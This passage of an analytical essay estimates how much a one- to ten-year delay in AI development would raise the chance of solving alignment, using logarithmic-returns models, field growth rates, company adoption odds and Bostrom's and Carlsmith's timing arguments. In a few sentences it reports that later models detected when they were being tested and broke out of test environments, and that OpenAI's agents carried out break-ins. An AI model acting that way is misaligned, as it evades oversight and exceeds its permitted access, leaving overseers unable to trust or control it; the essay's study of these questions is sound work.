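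Their proposal would also slow direct work on alignment, because they wanted the share of researchers doing it to fall from about 80% to 50%. If everyone is equally productive, 50 people need 16 years to do what 80 would have done in ten, so the change would have to add six years just to make up for the lost work. But they wanted the most promising researchers to stay, and thought the best might be worth more than 50 to 100 times the median. If those who left had supplied only 5% of the output, about six extra months would be enough.

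Other critics thought attempts to buy time could backfire. Habryka feared that telling people how powerful AI would become mostly made them want to help build it, and that a community devoted to persuasion would get worse at thinking.

### How much work fits into the year

The following example is an illustration. It assumes a field of 600 technical full-time equivalents that has always grown by 21% a year, although the headcount behind these figures is incomplete and its growth rate is uncertain. With *g* for the growth rate, the stock of effort is

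*N* / ln(1 + *g*) = 600 / 0.191 ≈ 3,150 researcher-years

Over the next year, the field grows from 600 to 726 people and supplies about 660 researcher-years, adding 21% to all the researcher-years accumulated before it. When a field grows exponentially, its accumulated effort grows at the same rate as its headcount.

An undercount therefore matters less than the growth rate. If the field had always been twice as large, the stock and the added year would both double, and the year would still add 21%. With 30% annual growth, the stock would be only 2,290 researcher-years, and the year would add 30% to it.

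That work would cost about $200 million at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for a nonprofit researcher. Funders could afford it without a delay, but the field doesn't have 660 more researchers to hire.

A one-year delay adds a year just before powerful AI arrives, when the field is largest. If powerful AI is five years away and growth continues, there will be about 1,560 researchers by then, and the added year will contain 1,710 researcher-years, compared with 660 in a year starting now. But the stock of past research will also have grown, to about 8,160 researcher-years, so the added year will again increase it by 21%.

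### From effort to a chance of success

Doubling the effort spent on a problem rarely doubles the chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models what to expect when nobody knows how hard a problem is, and his lecture *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014) covers the same models. He assumes that each problem is solved once the effort spent on it passes some threshold. He focuses on cases where people are unsure even of the threshold's order of magnitude, so they would give no tenfold range more than about a 30% chance of containing it.

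For such problems he suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. The threshold is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. If it lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

*P* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to this chance, a pattern called logarithmic returns. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt extended the idea from one problem to a research field with many problems, which probably describes alignment better.

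Suppose that, before any work began, alignment could have required anywhere from 100 to one million researcher-years, and each tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000, had a 25% chance of containing the amount needed. The chance of success was then 37% in the first 3,150 researcher-years and 2.1% in the next 660. Since the field hasn't succeeded yet, the chance of success in those next 660 researcher-years is now 2.1% divided by the remaining 63%, or 3.3%.

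Starting directly from today's stock gives the same result:

ln(1.21) / ln(1,000,000 / 3,150) = 0.191 / 5.76 ≈ 3.3%

If the field stopped growing and supplied 600 researcher-years, the extra year would add 3.0 percentage points. If AI labour multiplied the work of those 600 people by five, the extra year would add 11.6 points.

The upper limit of one million is a guess. That much work would take 10,000 people a century. The table shows the gain in percentage points for other limits.

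| Most effort that alignment could need (researcher-years) | Field grows by 21% | Field stays at 600 | Field stays at 600, AI multiplies its work by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 57.9 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 19.4 |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| 10 million | 2.4 | 2.2 | 8.3 |

Assuming that alignment might need as many as ten million researcher-years, rather than one million, lowers the figure in the first column by less than a point, but assuming that 10,000 would certainly be enough makes the gain five times as large.

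Under these assumptions, an extra year is worth the same to a growing field whenever it comes. Seen from today, a year added five years from now is still worth 3.3 points, because the field's larger workforce by then exactly offsets diminishing returns. If the workforce stayed at 600, the same year would be worth only 1.6 points.

As an alternative to the logarithmic curve, Cotton-Barratt discusses a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success when the stock grows from *z* to *z*′ is then 1 − (*z*/*z*′)^*α*, where a smaller *α* means a harder problem. With *α* = 1, doubling the stock gives a 50% chance of success and the extra year gives 17%. With *α* = 0.1, the chances are 7% and 2%. He thought people would find it easier to guess an upper limit than *α*.

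Returns could also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if lines of inquiry differ enormously in promise and researchers take the best ones first, all later work combined may add only a bounded amount. This would look much like logarithmic progress for a long time, so researchers might not notice the difference until late.

### Why the last year might be worth more

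The calculation treats a researcher-year as the same amount of work whenever it happens. Larsen and colleagues thought a year at the end would be much more useful, because researchers would understand the problem better and know which kind of system they had to align. They could also have AI assistants, which might make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as one in 2022.

How much extra time researchers get with the most advanced systems depends on the kind of delay. If a test reveals dangerous behaviour and companies stop just before deployment, researchers get the whole year with nearly finished systems. If companies publish less and progress slows in general, the extra time is spread over every stage of development, and researchers get only part of it with the best systems.

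The last column of the table shows what a fivefold multiplier would do. A tenfold multiplier would add 18.5 points with the limit at one million. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that AI speeds up all the work equally, and agents still did badly at open questions in 2026. If agents speed up only half the work fivefold and people do the other half at the old pace, total output rises by two thirds and the year adds 4.8 points.

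AI labour will also have added to the stock before the extra year begins. If the field has already worked at five times its old pace for two years, the next year adds 4.9 points instead of 11.6. A delay would therefore benefit most from AI assistance if it came soon after the assistants became useful, though the extra year would still add more with them than without them.

Earlier work also has an advantage. Emrik suggested that a good technical idea makes everyone who learns it a little more productive, and that such ideas take time to spread. A method discovered in the last year before powerful AI may solve a problem directly, but it has little time to improve other research.

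### Researchers are not equal

The 600 full-time equivalents include leading scientists and people in their first research job. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety used models that allow for such differences to compare training programmes and conference events. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures their benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a calendar year of labour multiplied by three weights:

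- the type of researcher, compared with a research scientist
- the person's ability, compared with a standard level
- the relevance of the topic, compared with adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with manipulated inputs)

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts one scientist as much as ten doctoral students. In the comments, one person defended this ratio on the grounds that their citations probably differ by more than ten to one. A reader who had looked through the published code could not find where the number came from.

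Weights like these change the one-year calculation only if the mix of researchers changes. If everyone counts for half as much, the stock and the added year both halve. But if the year's growth comes entirely from newcomers who each count as a tenth of an established researcher, the year supplies 606 effective researcher-years instead of 660. The gain is then 3.1 points, only slightly more than in a field that doesn't grow.

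If researchers' output is more unequal, a few people become very important. Suppose a tenth of the 600 researchers do 90% of the useful work. Ten of those 60 people then supply 15% of the field's output, while 100 typical researchers supply about 2%. If a company moved ten such people to other work during a delay, the field would lose far more output than a hundred typical recruits could add. This is hard to plan around. Larsen and colleagues thought that even among the top tenth of junior researchers, nobody could reliably tell who would become exceptional.

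The Center for AI Safety's models also reduce the value of research by 20% for each year that it starts later, because early work in a small field can influence everyone who joins afterwards. At that rate, one research year now is worth six that begin in eight years. The logarithmic model implies almost the same discount, with each additional researcher-year worth 17% less every year because the stock grows by 21% a year. Someone who expects better AI systems to make research 20% more valuable each year would instead value a research year now at less than a quarter of one in eight years.

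The models give very generous results for events. A single workshop at a machine-learning conference cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 quality-adjusted research years, more than half the unadjusted total for an extra year of the whole field. Some events may well be excellent value, since they can redirect experienced scientists who already have salaries. But it is hard to believe that two workshops are worth more than a year's work by 600 people, so the models' weights are more useful than their totals.

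### Nearly solved, or out of reach

Cotton-Barratt's approach is for people who know almost nothing about how difficult a problem is, and anyone who knows more should depart from it. When Covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but it was obvious that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not vaccinate the world, though an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

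If alignment includes a large task whose size people can estimate, such as testing every component of a complex system, an extra year may not be enough to finish it. Suppose the task needs 10,000 researcher-years. The field has done 3,150 so far, so one more year could not complete it. In ordinary research the work would still be useful, because others would continue it. But in the last year before powerful AI arrives, others may not be able to continue it in time.

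Alignment could instead be nearly solved. If it certainly needs no more than 5,000 researcher-years, the extra year has a 41% chance of completing it. If existing methods are already good enough, the year adds nothing to the chance of success, though people might learn during it that they can rely on those methods. Larsen and colleagues assumed that current approaches were unlikely to work. A reader who thinks companies have mostly solved alignment should expect much less from a delay than Larsen and colleagues did.

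Research may also be unable to solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible, which neither of his distributions allows for. The simplest correction is to multiply the gain by the probability that research can solve the problem. If that probability is 50%, a gain of 3.3 points becomes about 1.7. The probability should fall the longer research continues without success, which is a reason to expect less from further years.

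All of this treats alignment as either solved or unsolved. Partial results can also help, such as a method that works only on weaker systems or catches half of all attempts at deception. A model with a single threshold leaves them out, so it probably understates the value of a year in which the field makes steady progress without finishing.

### Solutions that companies don't use

A solution reduces risk only if the company that builds the system uses it. Larsen and colleagues considered known proposals for aligning powerful AI on short notice. They estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind built such a system within the next few years, there was about a 20% chance that the company would use any particular proposal. If the same chance applied to the whole solution, the gain would fall from 3.3 points to 0.7.

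Their estimate dates from 2022, and companies have since built larger safety teams. It was also for individual proposals, some of which a company could reasonably do without, so 20% is probably too low for a complete solution backed by good evidence. But even at 60%, the gain falls to 2 points.

Adoption may also depend on the reason for the delay. A company that accepts a year's delay because it fears catastrophe would probably also pay for an expensive safety method, but one forced to wait by law might not. Larsen and colleagues counted greater willingness to pay as a side benefit of their proposals. If that willingness raised the chance of adoption from 20% to 40%, it would double the expected value of all alignment results, including those from before the added year. That could easily be worth more than the extra research.

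### How the result compares with other estimates

One published set of models measures the value of a safety career in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. All the models start with 350 people in the field.

| Assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|
| Growth to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 points, in a straight line | 10 |
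| 100,000 people would cut it by 20 points, with logarithmic returns | 49 |
| The 350 already cut it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of this | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |

If solving alignment would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the 3.3% chance of solving it in the one-year example lowers that risk by 0.66 points, or about 6,600 microdooms. That is ten microdooms per researcher-year, so one person would need about five years to avert the 49 in the second row.

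The figures are close mainly because they share assumptions, including the 20 points and the logarithmic curve. The models' author called them extremely naive. One critic objected that most research has little lasting influence and that someone else would often have done it later anyway. The objection about influence applies equally to the one-year example. The objection about timing is weaker there, because research delayed past the last year before powerful AI may come too late.

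The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more elaborate comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk of catastrophe, but meanwhile about 170,000 people a day die of disease and old age. He describes safety progress as the percentage by which the remaining risk falls each year. At 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year.

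If all the risk comes from unsolved alignment, and companies would use a solution, a 3.3% chance of solving alignment means safety progress of 3.3% a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls 1% "very slow" and 10% "moderate". In its more detailed scenarios, progress before AI reaches general human-level ability is 5% to 10% a year. The logarithmic model gives 5% if the upper limit is about 140,000 researcher-years, and 10% if it is about 21,000. Bostrom's scenarios are therefore more optimistic than the example with a limit of one million, though his rates also include progress from precautions other than alignment research.

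He expects progress to be much faster once researchers can study the system they have to make safe, and to slow again after they find the easiest improvements. He estimates that research would cut the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% to 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. At these rates, the first year would reduce risk by 43%, for example from 50% to 28.5%. An extra year of research before such systems exist would reduce a 50% risk only to between 45% and 47.5%, and an extra year in the final phase would reduce it to 49%.

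This supports what Larsen and colleagues said about the end, but Bostrom assumes the burst of progress rather than deriving it from evidence. He advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers. If the first months with the real system were no more productive than the years before, a pause at that point would lose most of its advantage.

His simplest model also shows how large the gain from a year must be to justify waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death today (1 in 40), *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Setting the benefit of waiting a moment longer equal to its cost gives the risk at which people alive today should stop waiting:

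*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With safety progress of 10% a year, this level is 18.6%. A 20% risk would take about eight months to fall to that level, which matches the wait given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

With progress of 3.3% a year, the threshold is 41%. Someone who cares only about how long people alive today will live, and who puts the risk at 20%, should not want to wait for that research. If AI labour raised progress to 11.6% a year, the threshold would fall to 16%, and the same person should want a short delay. If companies had only a one-in-five chance of using the solution, progress would be 0.7% a year and the threshold would rise to 77%.

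These thresholds leave out future generations, which Bostrom set aside for later work. He notes that he showed in 2003 that, in theory, even very long delays can be best for someone who counts future people and wants to lower existential risk. For such a person, even the 0.7 points that remain when companies rarely adopt solutions could justify a year's wait, if the delay didn't create other risks of similar size.

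## Would a longer delay let the field's growth compound?

If the field kept growing during a ten-year delay, the delay would help alignment far more than ten times the first year's work, but it is unclear whether that growth would continue. Growth may depend on time, because newcomers become mentors after some years and train newcomers of their own, whatever AI companies do in the meantime. Or it may depend on AI progress, because new models draw people into the field and make AI companies valuable enough for their owners to fund it. In that case, halting AI progress could also halt the field's growth.

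### Five and ten years

The one-year example assumed 600 full-time researchers, 3,150 researcher-years of past work, and an upper limit of one million researcher-years on what alignment could need. If the field grows at a rate *g* during a delay of *t* years, its work in the delay comes to

*W* = 600 × ((1 + *g*)^*t* − 1) / ln(1 + *g*)

researcher-years, or simply 600 × *t* if it doesn't grow. The chance of solving alignment then rises by

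ln((3,150 + *W*) / 3,150) / ln(1,000,000 / 3,150)

The table gives this gain in percentage points.

| Growth during the delay | One year | Five years | Ten years | Researchers after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 3.3 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 4,040 |
| 10% a year | 3.2 | 13.8 | 24.9 | 1,560 |
| None | 3.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 | 600 |
| The field shrinks by 10% a year | 2.9 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 210 |

If the field grows by 21% a year, a one-year delay is worth only a tenth more than if the field stayed the same size. A five-year delay is worth about 40% more, and a ten-year delay almost 80% more. In a field of constant size, each year's work adds proportionally less to what researchers have already done, so the first year of delay adds 3.0 points and the tenth only 1.2. A field that grows by 21% a year adds 3.3 points every year.

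If 100,000 researcher-years would certainly be enough, ten years would add 55 points with growth and 31 without. A different limit changes both figures but not their ratio, so the relative advantage of growth is the same however hard alignment is. That advantage depends on newcomers becoming as good as the people they join, which takes time, but someone who enters the field at the start of a ten-year delay could be supervising others for most of it.

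### What has driven growth so far

Money and interest have followed AI progress. Donations grew several-fold as AI companies became more valuable, and the number of safety papers at leading conferences grew much faster after 2023 than before.

The headcounts, by contrast, show no clear acceleration after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Todd's figures imply growth of 27% a year from 2017 to 2022, and McAleese's imply 21% to 30% a year from 2022 to 2025. If public excitement about AI determined how fast the field grew, the later rate should be clearly higher. The counts are too rough to rule out a moderate increase, but they fit the view that a shortage of supervision limits growth and that most of the extra interest has added applicants rather than researchers.

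A long queue of applicants would also protect the field for a while if interest fell. In summer 2026, MATS's mentors ranked 50% more applicants than received offers. If interest had fallen equally among applicants of every quality, MATS could have lost a third of its applicants and still made as many offers to people its mentors had ranked. That is less protection than you might expect from an acceptance rate of 5.7%, but it is enough for the first years of a delay.

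Funding also leaves the field room to grow. If a third of the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 went to technical research, it would pay for 2,000 people at $300,000 each. A field of 600 growing by 21% a year would take more than six years to reach that size, so this level of funding would be enough until then even if funders had to pay every salary. Donations could therefore stop rising at the start of a delay without immediately holding the field back. A fall in donations would be more serious, and could happen if a halt to AI progress reduced the value of the shares that many donors own.

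Public money depends less on share prices. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with more than £15 million. It has since raised the total to £27 million and announced its first 60 grants. But this is a small sum, and the fund isn't wholly independent of the industry, because its partners include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

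The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. It has many concerns besides AI, so some of that growth would probably continue through a slowdown. But over a decade, a movement can lose its donors or drift from its original aims.

All this evidence comes from years in which AI improved quickly. AI has kept improving for as long as an alignment field of any size has existed, so nobody has observed how the field would behave if AI stopped improving.

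The cause of the delay probably matters as much as its length. Governments probably won't restrict AI development unless something alarms them, and the same alarm would bring the field recruits and money. The July letter on pacing, for example, came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins. If AI slowed because investors lost interest, there would be less money and less alarm. Even after an accident, alarm may fade, because several quiet years could make the warnings look exaggerated. In a ten-year delay, the field would still need recruits long after the event that caused it.

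### What the pauses of 2026 did

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were far too short to test either explanation of growth. At 21% a year, a field of 600 people gains about 13 in six weeks, and no existing headcount is precise enough to show a change that small.

The pauses moved people within companies, but much of what Anthropic's transferred engineers do is security work. Repairing a software vulnerability makes a model harder to steal or misuse, but doesn't reveal whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended, or how to train one that does. For the field's growth to compound, some of the engineers would have to stay in safety work, learn alignment research and eventually supervise others.

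If a fifth of 100 transferred engineers did so, the field would gain 20 researchers, a worthwhile addition and about as many as it normally gains in nine weeks. A longer and wider delay could free many more people, since the companies employ thousands of staff who know how to train large models. One objection to slowing AI that Grace collected in 2022 was that capabilities work is very good preparation for alignment work, so careful people shouldn't avoid it. If that is true, a delay would free the people who need the least retraining.

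Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026) that companies can spend more of their resources on safety research if they drop out of the race, and can give the results to everyone, but that they then fall behind the companies that carry on. In OpenAI's summer pause, however, most of the freed computing power went to other models.

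### Early and late delays

The gains in the table assume that the delay comes at the end, just before powerful AI would otherwise arrive. This timing matters a great deal if the field's growth depends on AI progress, but not if it depends on calendar time, because then the field gets the same number of extra years to grow whenever the delay comes.

Suppose that powerful AI is five years away, and that the field would grow from 600 to 1,560 people by then. A delay adds five years, and the field grows only when AI advances. Seen from today, the gains are:

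| Form of the delay | Extra researcher-years | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops now for five years, then resumes | 3,000 | 5.4 |
| Progress runs at half speed for ten years | 5,000 | 8.3 |
| Progress stops for five years just before powerful AI arrives | 7,800 | 11.6 |

The late stop adds more than twice as much as the early one because more people are in the field to use it. With calendar-driven growth, each of the three delays would add 16.5 points.

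One commenter in an older debate about slowing AI argued on similar grounds that extra time is more valuable late in AI development. As risks become more immediate, the commenter said, people invest much more in safety and their research becomes more useful. The commenter thought most of the safety community's work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, but that the average difference was smaller. If a late year is worth two early ones, losing a year now and gaining six months later breaks even.

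One participant in the same debate argued that the world would probably be better off if a company had built GPT-3 in 2010, because people would have had longer to respond and would have done more good safety research. In this view, faster AI progress did more good than harm until about the time of GPT-3, and more harm than good afterwards. An early delay could have slowed alignment research, but this is not an argument against a delay in 2026.

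Nobody knows when the end will come, so a company or government that follows these arguments and saves all its restraint for the most valuable moment may miss it. Grace also suspected that people tend to treat a delay that can't last forever as worthless, although she allowed that this might be unfair. In the example, an early stop with no growth still adds 5.4 points.

A longer delay could also change who controls AI. Many alignment researchers work at or with the leading companies, so a new method can quickly reach the people who train models. Over ten years, governments might take over the most advanced projects, or Chinese companies might overtake American ones, and today's researchers would have less influence over either. If the chance that developers adopt a solution fell from 60% to 30%, the chance of having one would need to double to keep the overall chance of success the same.

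### Would researchers learn anything?

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would harm alignment research. Alignment, like any engineering, depends on trial and error. A pause in 2023 would have forced researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought companies could already align fairly well.

Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little at best and spread misleading ideas at worst. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become entrenched because no experiment can refute them. Safety researchers might also need government approval for their experiments, which would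 slow them further.

If Belrose is right, compounding could make things worse. Mentors trained during the winter would pass its mistakes on to a growing number of students, and the problem would not show up in the headcount.

In a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic called the claimed need for larger models "suspect" and said that such a need would make any slowdown harmful, however well governments carried it out. The critic agreed that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely.

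Events since then support parts of both positions. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, but later models detected when people were testing them and broke out of test environments. Researchers would have found it hard to study such behaviour with only GPT-4, which was a good reason not to stop in 2023. In 2026, researchers have those later models and would keep them during a pause unless it also stopped companies from using them. Chen and colleagues reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, which researchers could have used during almost any pause that allowed some training.

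The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to a pause today, because the field had no general-purpose models then. A field that paused now would have several years' worth of them and thousands of unfinished experiments. The field could still stagnate, but probably only after researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing models, which is more likely in the ninth year of a delay than in the second.

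### A ten-year delay with AI researchers

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In Axios' *First look* at the proposal, co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

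The plan, called Plan A, doesn't rely on growth in the number of human researchers. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that if only humans did the research, a decade "probably wouldn't be enough". This is consistent with the logarithmic example, in which ten years give only a one-in-three chance of success even with 21% growth.

Instead, AI would keep improving under a ceiling that both governments raise together, until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Progress would then pause for some years while these systems work on alignment. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the systems could put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. Human researchers would contribute about 18,000 researcher-years over ten years if the field grew 21%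 a year.

Even ten billion researcher-years would be a thousand times an upper limit of ten million. If an AI researcher-year counted as much as a human one, growth in the human field would be irrelevant. But people would still have to check the AI researchers' work. In a reply to a critic of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agreed that making AI systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The plan relies on having a lot of time with roughly human-level systems and on giving many people access to them. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Wider access and publication could both help the human field grow, since researchers could study the most advanced systems without joining a company.

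The plan also avoids much of the risk that a halt to AI progress would stall recruitment, because AI would keep improving for several years and the field would already be large when the stop came. The greater uncertainty is whether governments would adopt anything like it, and the project puts the chance of that at 5% to 20%.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Treaties tend to collapse. For example, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing AI chips, but a government could use the remaining 1.5% for a secret programme, which might produce dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

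Carlsmith agrees that human researchers are too scarce and slow to solve a hard version of the problem without a very long delay, and he also sees automated alignment research as the main purpose of the extra time. He is less confident about how long a delay could last. He thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and he expects those years to be the most valuable for research anyway. In the table, those years are the most valuable for a field of constant size, but not for a growing one.

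Carlsmith also offers a way to decide when to stop waiting. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and uses 0.1% as the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, then for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future, another year of delay is worth it as long as research lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. That threshold rises to 1 percentage point for people who care mainly about those alive today.

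As before, we assume that solving alignment would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. A growing field reduces the risk by 0.66 points in every year of the delay, while a field of constant size reduces it by 0.6 points in the first year and 0.24 in the tenth. Both yearly reductions stay above 0.1 points for the whole decade. Someone who required at least 0.3 points a year would accept a delay of ten years if the field were growing, but six if its size were constant.

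Some people would use a much longer delay to make researchers more capable, for example through genetic selection or brain implants. Carlsmith expects most such methods to take more than a decade. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* thought this was the best reason for a delay of more than 25 years, because alignment may be too hard for people of today's intelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster, and that raising everyone's intelligence substantially within 30 years was almost impossible.

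### When everything else grows too

During a delay, the resources for building dangerous AI can grow as well. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years, or about 32% growth a year. If research on chips continued through a ten-year pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power, while an alignment field growing by 21% a year would be less than seven times as large. Kokotajlo expects the world's total computing power to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold during an agreement.

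Algorithms could improve even faster. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. But he expects progress to slow in a pause, because fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have less computing power for experiments. One reader of *AI 2040* believed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale and computing power, in which case limits on chips would slow it considerably. Another feared that someone would publish a far more efficient method during the delay, and wanted to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another. Kokotajlo's group answered that such secrecy would also make it harder for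 outsiders to judge the risks.

Staff numbers matter too. If the number of capabilities researchers kept growing by 35% a year while safety grew by 21%, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would triple in ten years. A delay might reverse this trend, since companies that can't train larger models have less reason to hire people to do so. But Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to labs in countries without a pause.

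A larger safety field can therefore lose ground to AI capabilities, but that doesn't necessarily make the delay harmful, because researchers keep the alignment work they did during it. The danger is that chips built during the delay make AI advance much faster once it ends, leaving researchers less time to study the most relevant systems.

Suppose that AI would normally take two years to go from nearly dangerous to dangerous. A field of 600 people would do 1,200 researcher-years of work in that final stretch. After a five-year delay with 21% annual growth, the field would have 1,560 people, but if the resources accumulated during the delay shortened the final stretch to six months, they would do only 780 researcher-years of work in it. They would also have done about 5,000 researcher-years during the delay. The delay would therefore reduce the total value of the research only if a researcher-year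 in the final stretch were worth more than about 12 times as much as one during the delay. If the field had stayed at 600 people, that threshold would be about 3.3 times.

Someone who thinks late work is ten times as valuable should therefore see the delay as slightly useful if the field grows and clearly harmful if it doesn't. That conclusion changes if researchers already have nearly dangerous systems to study during the delay, as in Plan A, because their work then also counts as late work.

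Rules can also keep the final stretch from shrinking. Under Plan A, governments would destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it collapsed. Carlsmith would require developers to show that each new level of capability is safe before they move on, so the accumulated resources would not all be released at once. Belrose doubted that governments would manage such a careful schedule, and pointed out that even a gradual release leaves companies with better hardware than they would otherwise have had at that stage. Still, a longer final stretch could help a great deal. If it lasted a year instead of six months, the field of 1,560 would do more work in it than 600 people would have done in the original two years.
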